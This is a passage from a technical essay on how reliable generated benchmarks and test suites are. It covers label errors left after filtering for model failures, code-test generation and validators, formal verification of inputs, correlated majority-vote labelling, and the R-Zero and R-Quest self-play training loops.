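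By these numbers, about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survived this filter, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. So *g* was far below the 90% in the worked example, presumably because classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels sometimes reproduce the mistakes in them. The invalid share still rose because correctly labelled images were much less likely to survive. Stricter filters raised it further. Each time the number of surviving images halved, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of 1.34 when Guo tightened the filter by adding classifiers, and by a factor of 1.49 when one classifier had to fail on more views of the same image.

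Only 11% of the surviving images were what a benchmark builder wants, with a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier recognised. Photographs labelled by people differ from generated test cases, so the 61% is not a reliable estimate for a generator. But the comparison isolates the effect of selection, because filtering removed images without changing the remaining ones or their labels.

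Selecting for failure doesn't always leave a benchmark full of errors. ImageNet-A consists of clear photographs that people picked from those a classifier had misidentified. An annotator who checked a sample for Guo found that 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. AdVQA, a set of questions about images written to fool a model, has fewer disputed answers than the ordinary set Guo compared it with (10.5% against 19.2%). Its builders had discarded questions that annotators judged invalid, which Guo suggests is the reason.

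ImageNet-A also shows that a verifier's accuracy can drop sharply from one dataset to another. A pair of model judges that had to agree before an image counted as mislabelled caught 68% of the wrong labels in filtered ImageNet images, but only one of the 14 that the annotator had found in the ImageNet-A sample.

### Kinds of defect

The simplest defect is a wrong reference answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe a school arithmetic question in which two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. Together they eat 240, but the answer key has 150 because the official solution counts only one apple a day for one of them. In the multiple-choice version, 240 isn't among the options.

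Other questions are ambiguous. In one, a man hires a carriage for three paid hours. The first costs $15 and each hour after that is "twice the cost". He owes $75 if the later hours cost $30 each, or $105 if the price doubles every hour. The answer key gives $75, but about 80% of the models answered $105.

A question can also lack a condition it needs, or contradict itself. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found one question about a curve whose equations were missing, and another that gave the number of cattle stalls as ten and later as twenty. They removed such questions because relabelling can't repair them.

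Sometimes the wording is clear but experts would defend more than one answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a question on metal fatigue that requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer is based on ten million, but one million is equally standard. The question should state which maximum to use, or the grader should accept both results.

The last kind of defect comes from editing a sound question in a way that changes the task. To create questions that a passage doesn't answer, a worker on the reading benchmark SQuAD2.0 changed "is" to "isn't" and produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Other changes can be much harder to notice. If a generator moves the refund shop's day-30 case from March to April and dates the request 30 April, the request falls on day 29. The reference answer, "yes", is still correct, but the case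 no longer tests the boundary. A target that miscounts the days would pass it, and the developer might conclude that the original failure was a fluke.

### What remains after an audit

Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues' benchmark of questions people find easy, shows that even a careful team may have to discard many questions. At least one of five models had to get each original question wrong at least once in four attempts, and at least one of seven models had to get each variant wrong. Of the 315 families, each a question and four variants, 251 were easy enough for people, and 136 of those passed an audit for faults.

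The first cut is weak evidence about validity. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to the person rather than the question, so the families dropped at this stage were mostly sound questions that people found hard. The audit is more informative. It eliminated 46% of the families it covered, but one bad original question or two bad variants were enough to eliminate a family, so the share of bad questions could have been as low as 9%.

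Selection for failure can't explain all of these losses. The team was looking for questions on which a failure would be surprising, which may encourage trick wording, and most of the image questions used generated pictures, which can have their own flaws. The audit didn't include a comparison group of questions by the same writers that hadn't been filtered for failure, so it can't show how many of the faulty families were due to the filter.

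No model was fully reliable, even on the questions that remained. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, answered every version correctly on all four tries in 92.4% of families. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest, did so in 18.6%.

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, likewise kept only questions that the models of the time had failed. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500. Only 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 needed revision and 689 remained uncertain. Not all of the 1,143 were invalid, since some had a fault only in the worked solution, which graders don't use. But *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a separate review of 99 of the physics questions, reports 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

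When Zhai and colleagues retested models on the questions whose wording or answer they had revised, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. Many of GPT-5.2's earlier failures were therefore due to errors in the benchmark's questions or answers. The size of the gain is less certain, because the experts had seen models' answers while checking the questions and may have been biased towards those answers.

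### Audits of ordinary benchmarks

Faulty labels are also common in benchmarks that nobody filtered for examples that models fail. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten widely used test sets and showed that label errors can change which models rank higher.

Vendrow and colleagues examined 15 older benchmarks on which models were close to perfect. They gave the questions to several leading models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and then removed or relabelled the faulty ones to make what they call "platinum" benchmarks. This method misses faulty questions on which all the models happen to match the key. Here are the results for three of the benchmarks:

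| Benchmark | Faulty questions | Average failure rate on the cleaned set | Share of original errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 30 of 300 | 1.6% | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 of 300 | 1.9% | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 5 of 200 | 7.7% | 10% |

The formula helps explain the differences. On GSM8K, the drop in errors after cleaning implies that models failed only about 18% of the faulty questions, so *g* was again much lower than in the worked example. Faulty questions still caused almost half of the errors because the models rarely failed sound ones. On Winograd, there were few faulty questions and the models often failed sound ones, so most errors were real. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean benchmarks, similarly attributes only 342 of 5,808 incorrect responses (6%) to faulty questions.

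Cleaning the benchmarks also made it easier to find real weaknesses. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up even when a division left no remainder, as when it answered that 738 buses were needed instead of 737. They generated similar problems and found that the model made the same mistake 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number.

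Inspecting every failure by hand is slow, so Land and Bikel looked for a way to rank questions by how suspicious they are. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks and the answers of 114 models. It describes the probability that a model matches the reference answer as

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Here *a* controls how steep the curve is, *c* is the probability for a very weak model and *d* is the probability for a very strong one. For a sound question, *d* should be close to 1 even if the question is hard. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, and flagged it if the second version fitted better. A flag therefore means that stronger models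 match the reference answer less often than weaker ones.

The method flagged 874 questions, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled. These figures rest mostly on the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each label, so it could have missed errors that strong models share, but Land and Bikel checked the most suspicious questions by hand.

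They traced the bad labels to three sources. The most common was a mechanical rule for deciding which answer is correct. RM-Bench, a test of whether models can pick the better of two responses, takes a good response and inserts an error into a copy. Its hardest version also shortens the good response and keeps the flawed one detailed, so when the user wants a recipe, the response labelled as better can be a single sentence describing the dish. Other errors came from earlier benchmarks. A textbook problem about a hawk dropping its prey has the answer 209.1 metres, but someone converting it to multiple choice marked 198.7 as correct, and a later benchmark copied the mistake. The remaining questions had no single best answer, for example because two of the options were the same.

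Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel set aside 27 questions on which every generative model disagreed with the answer key. They inspected these by hand and judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five a matter of taste. A search that kept only the questions every model failed would have collected these 27 and found no genuine weaknesses.

The method can also flag a valid question. Six of the flagged questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Land and Bikel assumed to be correct because experts had written and checked them. Weaker models seem to guess on these six, while stronger ones choose the same plausible wrong option. A targeted generator is meant to produce questions like these, so the pattern is a good reason to have someone review a question but not to discard it automatically.

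## Verifiers that execute code, compute answers or check proofs

Reviewing questions by hand is slow, but a computer can do much of the reviewing for some kinds of question. Computer algebra can check an integral, a proof checker can confirm a theorem, and some projects run code to label questions about videos. Programming problems show most clearly what these exact verifiers can and can't do.

In programming, a test case is an input to a program together with the output the program should produce, and the target is the model that writes the programs. A problem describes a task and sets limits on the input, such as a list of at most 100,000 numbers. The target's program must produce the right output on every test in a suite, usually within a time limit. The verifier of test cases is whatever determines which tests go into the suite, though researchers in this field often use "verifier" to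 mean the suite itself, because it grades programs. The verifier of test cases can check that an input obeys the stated limits and that a trusted program produces the expected output, but it can't check that the problem's author stated the right limits or trusted the right program.

### Soundness and discriminating power

A test is *sound* if a correct program passes it, and it has *discriminating power* if a wrong program fails it. A test can have either property without the other. Suppose the refund shop wants a program that reads the delivery date and the request date and prints "yes" or "no". The correct program starts counting on the day after delivery, while a faulty one counts the delivery day as day 1. For a parcel delivered on 1 March, here are four possible tests:

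| Request date | Expected output | Correct program | Faulty program | Sound? | Discriminating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | yes | passes | passes | yes | no |
| 10 March | no | fails | fails | no | yes |
| 31 March | yes | passes | fails | yes | yes |
| 31 March | no | fails | passes | no | no |

A test's discriminating power also depends on which wrong program is being tested. For example, the third test catches the miscounting program but not one that always prints "yes".

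A program normally has to pass every test in a suite, so each added test can catch more wrong programs but can also reject more correct ones. If every test had an independent 1% chance of failing a correct program, that program would fail a suite of 40 tests about a third of the time. ProbeAgent's first check was a minimal test for both kinds of error, requiring the reference solution to succeed and an agent that did nothing to fail.

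### Generating inputs and discarding invalid ones

Competition websites have thousands of programming problems but usually keep their tests secret. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, generated new tests for 26,600 of these problems at a cost of about $0.23 each. Their generator, GPT-4o, produces inputs in four ways:

- It writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the problem.
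- It writes a program that produces random inputs within the stated limits. These can be far larger than anything a model could type out reliably.
- If the output falls into a few categories, such as yes and no, it writes a separate input program for each category instead. Otherwise nearly all the random inputs might have the answer "no", and a program that always printed "no" would pass.
- It describes slow or faulty solutions that a programmer might try, then writes programs that produce inputs to defeat them.

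One problem shows why the last method is needed. Given the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row, a program must find the longest series of steps to the right that never goes up. A slow program tries every starting square in turn. With random heights, each attempt ends after a step or two, so the program finishes in time. If the heights fall steadily from left to right, every attempt continues to the end of the row, and the program needs about five billion steps for 100,000 squares. The generator's special inputs included a row like this, which exposed a slow program that had passed the random tests.

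None of the four methods guarantees a valid input, so the model also writes a *validator*, a short program that checks an input against the problem's limits. The prompt requires the validator to check anything the problem "guarantees". For example, in one problem the solver must find two different numbers between *l* and *r*, one of which divides the other, and the problem guarantees that such a pair exists. The validator rejects any input where *r* is less than 2*l*, because no such pair exists.

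However, He and colleagues let the validator skip conditions that would be slow or complicated to check. In an example from their prompt, the input is a list of sums calculated from a hidden ordering of the numbers 1 to *n*. The validator needs to check only the size of *n* and the length of the list, not whether the sums come from a real ordering. According to the prompt, mistakes are unlikely because a generator can easily start with a real ordering and calculate the sums from it. Whether an input meets the skipped conditions therefore depends on the generator.

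To get the expected outputs, the pipeline runs up to eight solutions written by people. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, it keeps the outputs they agree on. But for 6.6% of the 32,500 problems that He and colleagues attempted, every supposedly correct solution was wrong.

The suite also needs a special program to compare outputs for about a quarter of its problems, often because more than one output is correct. For example, one problem asks for the result of a division and allows an error of 0.001. TACO, an older collection of tests, compared the outputs as text and failed a correct program for printing a different number of decimal places.

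### What weak tests let through

Many wrong programs can pass weak tests. According to He and colleagues, 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, another older collection, are wrong. In a third collection, CodeContests, 46% of the passing programs give correct answers but are too slow.

They evaluated their own suites by comparing the verdicts with those of the competition sites. *Precision* is the share of passing programs that are really correct, and *recall* is the share of correct programs that pass. Tests with little discriminating power lower precision, while unsound tests lower recall. HardTestGen's precision was 11.22 percentage points higher than that of the older suites and its recall 11.03 points higher, averaged over two collections and four sources of programs. The precision figures varied a lot with who wrote the programs:

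| Author of the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTestGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% | 61.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
| People | 81.5% | 77.9% | 79.1% |

The gain was largest for the weakest model, but on programs written by people, HardTestGen's precision was slightly lower than TACO's. He et al. attribute this pattern to slow programs, which large inputs detect well. Exceeding the time limit accounted for 30.0% of the models' wrong programs but 14.9% of people's.

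The special inputs contributed a large part of the gain. For the programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, precision was 42.4% with only the small inputs that the model typed out, 64.7% after adding the random inputs, and 79.2% after also adding the special inputs. Recall fell by only 0.6 points in total.

On the hardest problems, precision for the same model rose from 17.8% with TACO to 55.9%, so 44% of the passing programs were still wrong, partly because the model rarely solves such problems. Suppose a suite passes every correct program and catches 95% of the wrong ones. If 50 of 100 programs are correct, about 95% of those that pass will be correct. If only 5 are correct, nearly as many wrong programs as correct ones will pass, and precision will be 51%.

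Testers often judge a suite by its line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Coverage can be complete even when the tests are easy. For example, small inputs run every line of the usual program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but they don't test its speed as hard as large consecutive Fibonacci numbers, which make it take the most steps for their size. In a comparison on 163 programs, He and colleagues found that SymPrompt, a method based on coverage, caught none of the 36 programs that were too slow, while HardTestGen caught them all. But HardTestGen also failed a correct program because the time limit was too strict for the computer running it, so whether a test is valid can depend on the machine.

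When a problem has no trusted solution, a model can write a program that tries every possibility, which is easier to get right than a fast one. This program is too slow to supply expected outputs for large inputs, so the suite's one large test checks only that the program being tested finishes in time. On 165 problems, tests made this way accepted 17.7% of wrong programs, compared with 32.5% for AceCoder, in which a model writes the inputs and outputs together.

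Test quality also affects training. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same 5,000 or so problems, once rewarding it for passing TACO's tests and once for passing HardTestGen's. On 105 other problems, its success rate on a single try fell from 38.5% to 37.0% with TACO's tests and rose to 39.4% with HardTestGen's. With ten tries, it rose from 56% to 57% with TACO's tests and to 65% with HardTestGen's. Because the evaluation set is small, the ordering is more believable than the exact gains.

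### Writing tests against faulty programs

HardTestGen's model only describes the faulty solutions that its tests are meant to catch. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the model write faulty solutions as programs. The method keeps programs that pass some but not all of a problem's existing tests, because these are nearly right. If several programs pass and fail the same tests, it keeps only one.

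The model then receives the faulty programs and a reference solution, and writes tests to tell them apart. A validator discards invalid inputs. The model's expected outputs are unreliable, so the method replaces them with the reference solution's outputs. It also drops any test that all the faulty programs pass. It then selects about 40 remaining tests that expose different combinations of faulty programs.

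Zhang and colleagues applied this to about 3,300 problems, with around 200 generated tests for each. The validator rejected about 30% of the tests, but when the researchers inspected the accepted ones by hand, they found that about 10% were invalid. The reference solution ran without failing on any of the tests, so running it did not reveal the invalid ones.

The paper's own example of an invalid test comes from a problem about a tree, a network with exactly one path between any two points. The input lists the connections and, for each point, the sum of its distances to all the others. The program must find the length of each connection, which has to be a whole number of at least 1. In the invalid test, eight points lie in a row and have the sums 32, 28, 22, 16, 16, 22, 28 and 32.

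No set of lengths fits these sums. Moving from the first point to the second brings seven points closer by the length of the connection and leaves one point further away by the same amount, so the sum should fall by six times the length. It falls by 4, so the length would have to be 2/3.

The validator confirmed that the numbers were in range and that the connections formed a tree, but it didn't check that suitable lengths existed. The reference solution gave the first length as 0, which the problem forbids, and that became part of the expected output. Correct programs by the target, Qwen3-32B, then failed the test. Simply adding up the distances in the expected output would have prevented this, because they total 32 for the second point, while the input gives 28.

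Zhang and colleagues illustrate the correction of outputs with a test that has the same fault. It has six points in a row with the sums 15, 12, 9, 9, 12 and 15, which would make the first connection 3/4 long. If each 12 were an 11, the input would be valid and every connection would have length 1.

Dropping the tests that all the faulty programs pass may even raise the share of invalid tests, as selecting for failure does elsewhere. Programs that agree on every valid input can disagree on an invalid one, so an invalid test has a good chance of being kept.

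Even so, the imperfect validator seems to have been useful. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on their tests, it scored 67.8 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 66.0 without the validator and 65.4 with the original tests. They also tried giving a small reward to programs that passed only some of the tests, so that a correct program wouldn't lose all its reward because of one bad test. This raised the score to 68.4 with the validator and 67.2 without it. Differences of a point or two could be partly noise, but partial rewards helped more without the validator, as we would expect, since more of the tests were invalid.

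### Proving that every input is valid

A generator that chose the lengths first and calculated the sums from them could never produce an impossible tree. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires a proof that a generator produces only valid inputs. The benchmark has 1,006 competition problems with solutions in the programming language Rust. Each problem has a *precondition* that formally defines the allowed inputs and a *postcondition* that defines how the output must relate to the input.

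For each problem, a model writes an input generator and a proof that every input the generator produces satisfies the precondition. A program called Verus checks the proof. A correct proof covers all the inputs the generator could produce, so nobody has to check them one at a time or trust an unproved validator.

The guarantee covers inputs aimed at likely bugs. The model looks in the problem for cases a programmer might mishandle, such as duplicate values, extreme sizes or numbers too large for the computer's usual format, and gives the generator special modes that produce them. When an input, like the lengths in the tree problem, is valid only if some hidden object exists, the model is instructed to construct that object first.

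The proof about the generator doesn't cover the expected outputs, which come from running the reference program. The competition site accepted that program, and Verus checked a proof that it satisfies the postcondition. The suites contain an average of 246 such tests per problem.

These guarantees depend on the preconditions and postconditions being correct. Xie and colleagues tested the postconditions by pairing valid inputs with wrong outputs, about 2,250 per problem, and checking that the postcondition rejected them. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. Its original postcondition accepted the answer [−9, −8].

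Of the 1,006 specifications, 132 needed correction, and two experts found 14 of these by reviewing the preconditions. An error in a precondition is especially easy to miss because Verus would still prove that every input satisfied the condition as written, even if the condition allowed inputs that the problem rules out.

The method also applies to only a limited range of problems. Xie and colleagues screened 3,654 problems and excluded 2,294, mostly because the solutions needed features or data structures that were unsupported or too complex. They dropped another 354 because neither the coding agent nor the experts could finish the verification in the time allowed. The remaining problems, 28% of those screened, tended to be easier.

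### Measuring suites against people's mistakes

A model that invents bugs and then writes tests for them may overlook mistakes that models seldom make. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,840 competition problems and about 37 incorrect human submissions per problem. They found that suites built from model-written tests missed people's bugs much more often than models' bugs. When they plotted the error patterns, the models' formed tight clusters, while people's were widely scattered.

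These gaps matter even if only models write the programs. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, which has its own tests. Those tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones.

A test suite's quality can be measured by its *detection rate*, the share of wrong programs that fail at least one test, and its *verifier accuracy*, the share of problems for which it catches every known wrong program. On 270 recent problems, with 50 tests each, random inputs gave a detection rate of 81.1% but a verifier accuracy of only 16.7%.

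More random tests help less and less, because they tend to catch the same programs. Ma and colleagues approximate the detection rate for *n* tests as

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)),

where *p* is the average chance that one test catches a wrong program and ρ measures how strongly the tests' successes are correlated. If *p* is 0.2 and ρ is 0.1, 50 tests are worth about 8.5 independent ones and catch 85% of wrong programs. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 10 independent tests and catch 89%. The formula rests on averages and is not a strict limit, but the measured detection rates did level off in this way. In the problem about the row of squares, thousands of random rows would all miss the slow program.

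SAGA uses people's solutions and mistakes to make the tests more varied. A model looks through ten correct solutions to each problem for special cases they handle. It also compares wrong submissions with the same person's later, corrected version to find what the person had overlooked. It then writes programs that generate test inputs based on these findings. On the 270 problems, SAGA had a detection rate of 90.6% and a verifier accuracy of 32.6%. With either the correct solutions or the corrected mistakes alone, the detection rate was about 88% and the verifier accuracy was 26% to 27%.

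The two measures can differ widely for the same suite. There were about 41 wrong programs per problem, so if SAGA's misses had been spread at random, only about 2% of its suites would have caught every wrong program. The actual figure was 32.6%, so the misses were concentrated in certain problems. A developer could use this to decide which suites to improve first.

Neither measure takes correct programs into account, so a suite that failed every program would score 100% on both. On 101 problems shared with LiveCodeBench, models' average scores were about 10% lower with SAGA's tests than with LiveCodeBench's. Much of that drop is probably due to SAGA catching more wrong programs, but tests that reject correct programs would also lower the scores. Measuring recall, as He and colleagues did, would help separate the two effects.

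### Correct relative to what?

Running code or checking a proof can confirm only that an answer agrees with a reference program or a formal specification. Xie and colleagues asked models to write the specification, program and proof for a problem themselves. For one problem, about positions in a sorted list, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program and proved that it satisfied a postcondition. Verus accepted the proof, and the program passed every test. But the postcondition required only that the answer contain two numbers, so a program that always returned [0, 0] would also have satisfied it.

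Xie and colleagues caught this by comparing the model's specification with their own, which experts had reviewed against the problem description. Some errors are hard even for experts to see. In a problem about tomato and cheese slices, the original specification allowed an empty answer when a solution existed, and the two reviewers at first disagreed about whether it needed correction.

The description itself can also be at fault. Given the shop's shortened policy, two programmers could write specifications with different starting days, and each could prove a program correct against their own specification. Neither proof would show that the policy was ambiguous.

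## Verifiers that rely on agreement among model answers

Many questions have no reference program or formal specification to check answers against. A simple substitute is majority-vote labelling, in which researchers ask a model the same question several times and take its most common answer as the reference. They usually also filter questions by *agreement*, the share of answers that match the most common one, and keep only those within a band such as 30% to 70%. Questions above the band are presumably too easy, while those below it have answers too scattered for the label to be reliable.

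A vote produces a label even when the question has no right answer. If the shop's refund policy says "30 days" without saying when the period starts, ten answers about the 31 March request might split six to four in favour of "yes". The vote would make "yes" the reference answer and count the other four answers as failures.

Another problem is that a target's own votes can expose only its occasional errors. For example, a target that always counts the delivery day as day 1 would answer "no" to a valid day-30 request all ten times, so "no" would become the reference answer and the target would pass. To find the errors it makes every time, a developer needs labels from another source.

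### When a vote beats a single answer

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of nine votes is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least five votes are, which has the probability

*P* = Σ C(9, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 5 to 9,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the nine votes.

| Accuracy of one vote | Accuracy of the majority of nine |
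|---|---|
| 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 98% |

As the number of votes grows, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches 100% on questions the model usually gets right and 0% on questions it usually gets wrong. This is a problem for targeted generation, which looks for questions that models usually get wrong.

Voting works better when there are many possible answers. If 40% of a model's answers are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong ones, each wrong answer gets about 10% and the right one will usually win. But wrong answers often concentrate on one option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for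 the best single model.

### Errors that the voters share

The table also assumes that the votes are independent. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model of dependent votes, in which a shared failure changes every voter's error rate at once on some questions. Suppose that each voter is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but a shared failure makes each voter wrong 90% of the time on the remaining fifth. Each voter's overall accuracy is then 74%. Nine independent voters with that accuracy would reach the right majority 94% of the time, but these nine do so only 80% of the time, and adding more voters doesn't help. Even when all nine agree, they are wrong a fifth of the time.

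Real panels of models behave in a similar way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The panel matched it 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates but independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent voters. Some items were chosen because people disagreed about them, so a few of the panel's "errors" may be defensible.

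Kohli uses the formula that Ma and colleagues used for correlated tests to calculate how many independent votes the panel is worth. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

An obvious remedy is to choose models from different developers, but this may help less than one would hope. For two models that wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which both accept the same false claim as

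*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10%, independent models would jointly accept 1% of false claims, and models with a correlation of 0.3 would accept 3.7%. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered as well, and they varied a lot. These tests read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

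Repeated answers from a single model have even more in common. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 model answers collected by 53 people, with 50 answers to each question. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time. This rose only to 52% on questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed, so strong agreement barely predicted correctness. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Its most common answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when agreement was high. These models are old, and a current one would get more of the questions right, but a generator looking for failures will move on to questions that the current model gets wrong.

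### R-Zero and the reward for disagreement

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a whole training loop on majority votes. It starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematical questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round has three steps:

1. The Challenger practises writing questions. The Solver answers each one ten times, and the Challenger earns 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, where *s* is the agreement. The reward is highest when half of the answers match the most common one and zero when all of them do. There is a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
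2. The Challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the Solver again answers each one ten times. The program keeps the questions on which three to seven answers match the most common one, which becomes the label.
3. The Solver trains on the questions that remain and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the label.

R-Zero aims for 50% agreement because of a mathematical result about learning. The distance between a model's current behaviour and the best possible behaviour on a question is at least proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly, and this product is largest when *p* is one half. *p* is unknown, so R-Zero uses agreement instead. But agreement can also be 50% on a question with no right answer, where *p* has no meaning.

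The loop therefore favours ill-posed questions. Given the shop's full policy, a competent Solver would answer the day-30 question the same way all ten times, so the Challenger would earn nothing and the filter would drop the question as too easy. If the policy didn't state the starting day, the answers might split five to five, which would earn the full reward and pass the filter. A sound question also tends to earn less reward as the Solver learns to answer it, while a vague one may continue to split the answers.

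Huang and colleagues expected the filter to improve quality because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or its label unreliable. This supports the lower limit of the band, which removes questions with scattered answers. But the filter keeps ambiguous questions with two natural readings, because they fall in the middle of the band, and the upper limit removes many of the clearest questions. The filter was still useful overall. Without it, a four-billion-parameter Solver's average on seven mathematical benchmarks fell from 49.07 to 47.35, although that comparison can't separate the filter's effect on quality from its effect on difficulty.

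With R-Zero, the same model gained about 6.5 points on the mathematical benchmarks in three rounds without any human-written questions or answers, but its performance dropped sharply in the fourth. The share of correct labels, judged against GPT-4o's answers, had already fallen from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

Wrong labels may not be the whole explanation. A much smaller model began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were right, while the larger one was still improving when only 49% were right. Both figures use Gemini as the standard for correctness, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on a model's own output may also reduce its variety or amplify its biases.

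### Checking the questions as well as the answers

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge the validity of 200 randomly chosen Challenger questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, which in this study accepted agreement of 30% to 80%, only 27.64% were valid. These figures imply that an invalid question in that round was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass.

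In a larger sample from all five rounds, 29% of the invalid questions contradicted themselves, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% lacked necessary information. A Solver's attempts can still agree on an answer to such questions if several of them ignore the same condition or make the same assumption.

The model GPT-5.6-Sol judged validity, so the percentages depend on how strict it is and how often it errs. The decline is more believable than the exact percentages because the same judge assessed every round, though it may have made more mistakes as the questions got harder.

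To test whether the invalid questions did any harm, Li and colleagues trained the same base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions had the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the second while trying to keep the topic and difficulty. By the end, training on the original version had barely raised the model's average on seven mathematical benchmarks, from 46.17 to 46.54, while training on the repaired version had raised it to 49.91.

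This is good evidence that repairing the questions helped, but weaker evidence that the invalid questions themselves did harm, because the repaired set also had 507 more usable questions. Training a third model on only the 766 valid questions would separate the effect of removing invalid questions from the effect of adding usable ones.

The Challenger's questions had also become repetitive. In the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample of 200. R-Zero penalizes repetition by grouping questions with similar wording, and it had split the most common type into 22 groups, each of which received only a small penalty.

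### R-Quest

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, adds two checks to the loop. Before self-play begins, they train the Solver on questions from R-Zero that GPT-5.6-Sol has labelled valid or invalid. The Solver receives a reward of 1 for answering a valid question correctly or for answering INVALID to an invalid one. It receives a penalty of 0.5 for rejecting a valid question, which discourages it from rejecting every difficult question.

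During self-play, the Solver first assesses each new question nine times. If more than half of the assessments are INVALID, the program discards the question and the Challenger loses reward. Otherwise, the Solver answers it ten more times, and the program calculates the agreement and the label much as R-Zero does.

The other check is for novelty. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others chosen at random from the same batch, and the Challenger gets no reward if any of them is essentially the same exercise. If a fraction *q* of the batch is of the same type, the question passes with a probability of about (1 − *q*)⁸, which is 43% when *q* is 10% and 6% when *q* is 30%.

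After ten rounds, R-Quest's Solver scored 51.92 on the mathematical benchmarks and R-Zero's scored 34.60, well below the base model's score. When Li and colleagues removed the validity check, performance collapsed in the later rounds. Removing the novelty check caused a milder decline.

From the fourth round on, GPT-5.6-Sol judged 94.5% to 97.5% of R-Quest's questions valid. The Solver had learned what to reject from the same model's labels, so these percentages, unlike the benchmark scores, partly measure how well the Solver learned GPT-5.6-Sol's standards, including any mistakes in them.

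On 297 questions kept out of training, the Solver from the tenth round rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but the reported figures imply that it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones on a single try. A validity check like this may discard many of the hard, valid questions that a search for weaknesses is meant to find.

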